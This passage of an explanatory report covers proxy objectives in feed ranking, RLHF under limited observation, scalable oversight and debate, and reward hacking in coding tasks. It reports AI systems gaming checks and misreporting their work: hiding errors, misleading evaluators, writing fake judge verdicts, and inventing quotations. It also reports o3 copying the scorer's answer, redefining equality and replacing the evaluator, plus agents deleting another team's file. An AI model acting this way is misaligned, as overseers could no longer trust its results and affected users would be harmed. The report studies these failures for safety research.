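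However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left about as much towards the other side. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and did not show readers more tweets from their own side.

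The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey.

A later study suggests that the choice of actions to reward also matters. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values users said they held. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users'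 values and the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts on X matched users' stated values, while replies matched them less well and, for Democrats, slightly opposed them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, the ranking would show them more posts to argue with. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their labelled engagement data came from only 149 people.

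### Experiments that change the feed

Audits show what a ranking selects, but not what happens when people use a different one. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady in which researchers built their own feeds for the social network Bluesky. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with chronological order, the feed ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

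The third feed demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts, and promoted constructive dialogue. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change what its users posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

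Turning off a ranking algorithm may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Turning it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, switching off the optimizer does not restore the starting state.

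Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on it. More targeted changes have produced small effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long experiment with 1,256 X users. Moving antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts down in the feed made people's feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and moving such posts up made them 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent.

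The largest of these experiments shows why a designer has to keep checking other outcomes after adding an attribute to the score. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization with no significant decline in experience.

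The rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. The model predicts an unavoidable trade-off only when the system is at its resource limit. If a platform's current ranking is not the best available even for its own business, a new ranking can improve both engagement and a property the company never scored. The experiment covered only desktop computers and could not measure how writers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that response to increase the benefits.

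### Adding surveys and other signals

One reply to the theorem is that platforms can score the omitted attributes too, and many already try. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used survey questions about individual posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Because few users answer, the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would. They also use quality ratings and controls such as "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding such signals can keep more users than ranking by engagement alone, so adding them does not always conflict with platforms' commercial interests.

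Engagement itself provides another signal. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that attracted a like-minded one. A ranking system can reward this breadth of appeal without surveying anyone.

The measurements are weak, though. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Accuracy also varied by user and type of content. Engagement is much easier to predict because platforms record so much of it, and it still dominates most rankings.

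Surveys can also miss what designers care about, the same construct validity problem that arose with the hospital's cost label. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set weights on the values they wanted in their feeds, and these feeds reflected those values much better than engagement ranking did. But Epstein, a co-author, told Stanford University (2026) that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes. Someone who wants to see fewer posts from political opponents can do so, whatever the effect on the wider community.

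Platforms could instead ask users about well-being or trust directly, but a change in ranking seldom shifts the answers enough for a typical experiment to detect. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being even in a six-month experiment with 9,386 participants. A company that adds well-being to its score may therefore be unable to tell a harmless ranking from one that slowly harms users. Outside researchers also have difficulty running such experiments because platforms increasingly restrict access to their data, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes.

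## Human judges who cannot see or check everything

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. The researchers trained the hand on these choices instead of writing a formula for a successful grasp. Instead of grasping, the hand learned to place itself in front of the object, where the camera's view made it look as if it had taken hold.

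A real grasp and a fake one looked the same from that angle, so no way of scoring the clips could tell them apart. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what the evaluators were missing.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

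The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in a cycle. A person compares two clips of a program's behaviour. The system fits a reward model to the person's choices so far and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that the model scores highly. It then shows the person new pairs of clips, selecting those for which its prediction of the person's choice is most uncertain.

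RLHF is useful for goals that people can recognise more easily than define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward formula for the same task and got a clumsier flip.

The usual mathematical model of RLHF assumes that people make noisy but sensible choices. Let G(s) be the total value to the person of a sequence of events s. The person prefers s to another sequence s′ with probability

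P(s over s′) = σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number β measures how consistent the person is. If two sequences are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If β is 1 and s is better by 2, the person picks s about 88% of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which behaviour is best, so in this model RLHF can recover what the person wants if the person sees everything that happened.

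### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that last assumption. In their model the person sees only observations O(s) and forms a belief about which events could have produced them. The person then compares the values that they expect, given that belief. If the designers run ordinary RLHF on these choices, the system learns

G_obs(s) = the average of G over the events the person thinks possible after seeing O(s).

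Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs. This average is the policy's apparent value, J_obs, and J is its true value.

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The person sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a log with no mention of CUDA could mean either that the installation failed or that the assistant never attempted it.

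Suppose the drivers alone are worth 1 to the person, and the drivers and CUDA together are worth 11. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If it fails, the total is −4 when the log records the failure and −5 when the assistant hides it. If the log shows nothing about CUDA, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant installed only the drivers or that it hid a failed installation. The person therefore values the outcome at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2.

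| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because the human evaluator rates a log with no output badly, but rates a visible failure even lower. RLHF would select the policy that shows errors only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a log with no output meant a hidden failure.

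Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A sequence's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it looks no better. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher. In the table, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

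The other failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy loses true value because it makes its behavior look better. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The underestimation error is the amount by which a sequence looks worse than it is. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's.

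In their example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails. A verbose setting also records success, but it fills the log with text the person doesn't want to see. Suppose Python alone is worth 1, Python and NumPy together are worth 6, or 5 with a long log, and a failed NumPy installation brings the total to 0. The NumPy installation again works half the time. The last two columns show how each policy looks to people who, seeing no mention of NumPy, think it 10% or 90% likely that the assistant installed it.

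| What the assistant does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the person is distrustful, RLHF selects the long log, an example of overjustification. If the person is trusting, it selects stopping, and the assistant gets credit for work it never did. RLHF does not select the default log at any level of trust, although it is the best policy, because it looks the same as stopping when the installation succeeds and worse when the installation fails.

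Lang and colleagues compare a policy that has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value with one that has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. They prove that if a given sequence of events always produces the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the first policy, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. The first policy must therefore have higher overestimation, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which makes it a case of overjustification.

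Designers who knew what the person believed could build that belief into the reward model. In simulations of the two examples, doing so led to the best policy in three of the four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though one of those successes was luck. It did not help in the fourth, the CUDA case with the numbers above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the person's choices determine only an average value for the two. The reward model can then assign a very high value to a successful installation with errors set to be hidden, without contradicting any of the choices.

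When a person's choices determine the reward, a small mistake about their beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Learning those beliefs in the first place is harder, because people differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system.

### Answers that look right

Sometimes evaluators have all the relevant material but not enough time or skill to judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a given problem.

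The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

For reading, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled the tests the students tended to write.

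| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely increased. After the model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the increase.

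Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students looked for first. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

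When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators might have caught more errors with more time, but companies that collect millions of ratings cannot spend an hour on each one.

These were small models from 2023. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much stronger model, though with an AI judge instead of people. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions, using as the reward the verdict of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the questions itself. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only for measurement.

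As in the earlier experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The trained model began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution, so a model would need different tricks to fool human judges.

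### Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones

Scalable oversight covers methods that help a weaker judge evaluate work they could not assess alone. Some of these methods make better use of what people already know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* considers questions that span several fields, where each specialist can only say that a particular option is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may know that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

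These partial judgments can still measure a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has K options, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model then matches the ruled-out option one time in K − 1, so

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of the model's answers that specialists ruled out).

If specialists rule out one wrong option on each four-option question, and 5% of the model's answers are ruled out, its estimated accuracy is about 85%. Nobody has to know the right answers to make this estimate, but it will be too high if specialists mostly rule out options that the model would never have chosen.

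Other methods let people use AI systems to help with the judging. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds up from questions that a person can answer unaided:

1. A model learns to imitate the person's answers to simple questions.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into subquestions, gives these to copies of the model and combines the results.
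3. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses copies of the new model to tackle a still harder question, and the cycle repeats.

If the person asks ten subquestions each time, an answer after three rounds approximates the result of working through a tree of 1,000 simple questions, though the person never reads more than ten results at once. Nobody has to score the final answer as a whole. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic tasks and found that it could learn complex behaviour without an external reward function.

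The method works only if people know how to split the questions into parts and small errors stay small. If simple answers are right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a combined answer is right only when all ten of its parts are, the result is right about 90% of the time after one round of combining and 37% after two. A person who cross-checks the parts could do better.

Recursive reward modelling trains a reward model on human judgements, as RLHF does, but gives the human evaluators help from AI assistants. Suppose a company wants to train a model to write programs too long for anyone to read. It first uses RLHF to train one assistant to summarise short pieces of code and another to point out likely faults, since people can check both kinds of output. Evaluators then use these assistants to compare long programs, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The finished system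 can then help people evaluate harder tasks.

A fault that every assistant misses will pass into the next reward model, and search will then favour programs with that fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately depends on human judgment. According to the survey, there is too little evidence to tell whether this method or debate works better for AI agents in use.

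### Debate and computational complexity

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which was more convincing. The systems train by playing this zero-sum game against each other. The researchers hoped that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood, because an opponent could point out any false step.

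A debate can narrow a large dispute until the judge has to check only one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and the other claims that a function gives a wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a call to an outside library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

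We can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to see roughly how much debate could help a judge. We replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The table shows which questions q such a judge can settle with different amounts of help.

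| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| One argument x | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| An argument x and a reply y | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | A larger class, with one reply |
| A polynomial number of turns | the first debater has a winning move against every reply, at every turn | PSPACE |

NP contains questions whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them, such as whether a large Sudoku grid can be completed. PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and his co-authors prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both sides play optimally.

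A board game shows why the extra turns help. Suppose a judge wants to know whether the first player can force a win within 50 moves. Checking every possible game would take too long, but two expert players can play one game while the judge checks that each move is legal. The judge learns the answer from that game, because if a forced win exists, the first player will have a good reply to every move and win, and otherwise the second player can prevent it.

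The proof assumes perfect players, and a real AI system may not be able to find the winning moves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original framework could require the honest debater to run an exponential number of steps. In their own protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater runs exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out in full an argument that people could judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

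### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to show where the error is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a question about prime numbers.

Let N be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no known method for ordinary computers finds them quickly. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. Both debaters know that at least one is false, but neither knows which.

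The honest debater has to pick a range to challenge, and the dishonest one then divides that range into ten again. This repeats each round. The honest debater has one chance in ten of picking correctly in the first round and one in 1,000 of picking correctly in all of the first three. The judge sees a series of true statements and rules for the dishonest debater.

This example is easy to fix because the judge could also run the fast test. But an argument about economics or a new drug could contain the same kind of flaw with no such test available. A dishonest debater only needs to divide the argument so finely that nobody can find the flaw, and can do this without knowing where the flaw is.

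Prover-estimator debate changes the honest side's task from finding the flaw to giving reasonable probabilities. It works like this:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
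4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is a × (v − p), where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the person finds the statement true and 0 if not. The prover sets a to +1 to claim that p is too low, −1 to claim that it is too high, or 0 to claim that it is about right. The estimator receives the negative of this reward. Earlier rounds use similar payments to penalise inconsistent probabilities.

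In the prime-number dispute, the estimator can say that each of the ten ranges is 90% likely to be free of factors but that exactly one of them is not. The original claim is therefore false. If the prover picks a range at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gains the prover nothing on average. The prover can gain only by knowing something about the ranges that the estimator does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with moderately more computing power than the prover can always find probabilities that leave the prover with almost no such advantage.

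The method rejects some correct arguments because small doubts about their subclaims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. That majority has ρ = 4, so a 5% doubt about each study puts at most a 20% doubt on the majority. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to hold has ρ = 100. If no two steps ever fail together, a 1% doubt about each step adds up to a 100% doubt about the proof.

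An honest prover can count on winning only if it has a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. Its guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of division. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256, which may be a weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide claims into very few parts.

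The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the new one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The theorem now covers the case where many subclaims fail at once, which matters because pieces of evidence often share a cause.

### Debates in front of real judges

Most early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read, though the debaters could quote from it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges made many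 of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Debate improved judges' accuracy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Earlier human debates of only one or two turns had also failed to improve it. Later experiments that hid a text from the judges found that stronger language models could help weaker judges. Hiding a text is a limited test, because a debater can settle the question by quoting from it, whereas an expert in chemistry cannot convey years of training in a quotation.

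In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a test with no hidden text. They recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the safety of mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after the arguments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the wider topic. The AI judges in the table had no such beliefs added.

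| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started unusually low, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. A developer might therefore be able to train only on confident verdicts, though these were just over a quarter of the total.

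For AI judges, the direction of the effect varied by model. The improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma were significant, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. These results matter because developers who train with debate will mostly use AI judges, since people are too slow and expensive to decide millions of debates.

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates included an argument designed to appeal to a cognitive bias. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the story, 119 sided with the debater who used it. Only two of the eight who did sided with that debater, but eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects judges from the bias.

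Debate may also help less as the gap between judge and debater grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can check.

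### Training with a critic

Debate may help a judge at first but stop helping after both debaters have trained to win. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to the mathematics experiment described above. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and argued against it as the critic. The weaker judge read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was the share against it.

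With the critic, the judge's verdicts agreed with the correct answers for much longer. The best accuracy on new questions was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Developers who have no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

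The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

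When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critique recovered most of the lost accuracy. In another trial, they used the correct answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but this was not enough to convince a weak judge, and it learned to persuade the judge only slowly.

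### Christiano's doubt

Christiano, who helped propose both amplification and debate, doubts that either can be enough on its own as AI systems become more capable. He expects such systems to build up inaccessible information, which they use internally but which people can neither check nor draw out by training on what they can check. Amplification passes on only what a person and a team of assistants can produce by asking and answering questions, so the final model's answers will not include useful knowledge that never comes up in that process. When he raised this doubt, he still regarded amplification as the best concrete strategy available.

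His examples include intuitions that people build up over years. A programmer may be sure that some code will be hard to maintain, with little evidence except that such hunches have usually been right. In a debate, that programmer could lose to someone who judged the code less accurately but argued better.

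## Programs scored by whether they pass tests

Scoring software seems to avoid the need for unreliable human judges, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Programmers write these checks as tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. Tests are fast and consistent, so AI companies can use them to score huge numbers of attempts.

The intended property is that the software does what the customer asked for and that other programmers can understand and change it later. The proxy is whether the software passes a set of tests, which cover only some possible inputs and do not measure how easy the code is to change. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

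### How a program can pass without solving the task

Suppose the task is to write a program that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Three tests check the years 2000, 2023 and 2024.

| Program | Tests passed | Wrong answers for 1900–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: applies the full rule | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| B: checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 |
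| C: answers yes for 2000 and 2024, and no for every other year | 3 of 3 | 47 |
| D: looks the year up in a typed list of leap years up to 2100 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

B would fail a test for 1900 but pass one for 2028, and C would do the reverse. D would pass every test in this range, but someone will have to extend its list before 2104.

Reinforcement learning on tests can favour programs like C. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A common method compares each reward with the average for the group, r̄:

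A = r − r̄.

Training then makes the steps in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two solve the task, one cheats and passes, and five fail. The average score is 3/8, so the cheat and the two solutions each get +0.625. If the task is too hard for the model to solve and only the cheat passes, the cheat gets +0.875 and the seven failed attempts get −0.125 each. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the model can't solve without it.

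### How o3 cheated on METR's tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described many cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its output was true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

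An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of METR's software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

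These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model review transcripts. In a set of runs by an older Claude model, it found three cases with the first method and four with the second, including two found by both, for a total of five. If each method misses cases independently, the usual estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The number would be higher if some cheats were hard to find with either method.

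METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, with 20 runs for each instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reprints the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
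| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. After o3 had produced the plan to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered no every time, so it was not simply confused about the task.

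People had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late.

A dataset released by METR (2025) contains 103 examples of models trying to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. To make such behaviour easier to count, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on a reviewer's judgment, but it counts only the use of planted loopholes.

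### Cheating rates in 2026

If a task has no honest solution, any pass must be a cheat, so cheating is easier to count. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models probably cheat less on tasks they can do honestly. Rogero reports that, on a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, as one would expect from training that rewards passing tests.

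Agents, models that act over many steps using tools, may also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

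The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. The table combines the tracker's scores with others reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

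| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance.

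Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than beating tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and would have passed a test that measured only free space.

Cheating also occurs in everyday work. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

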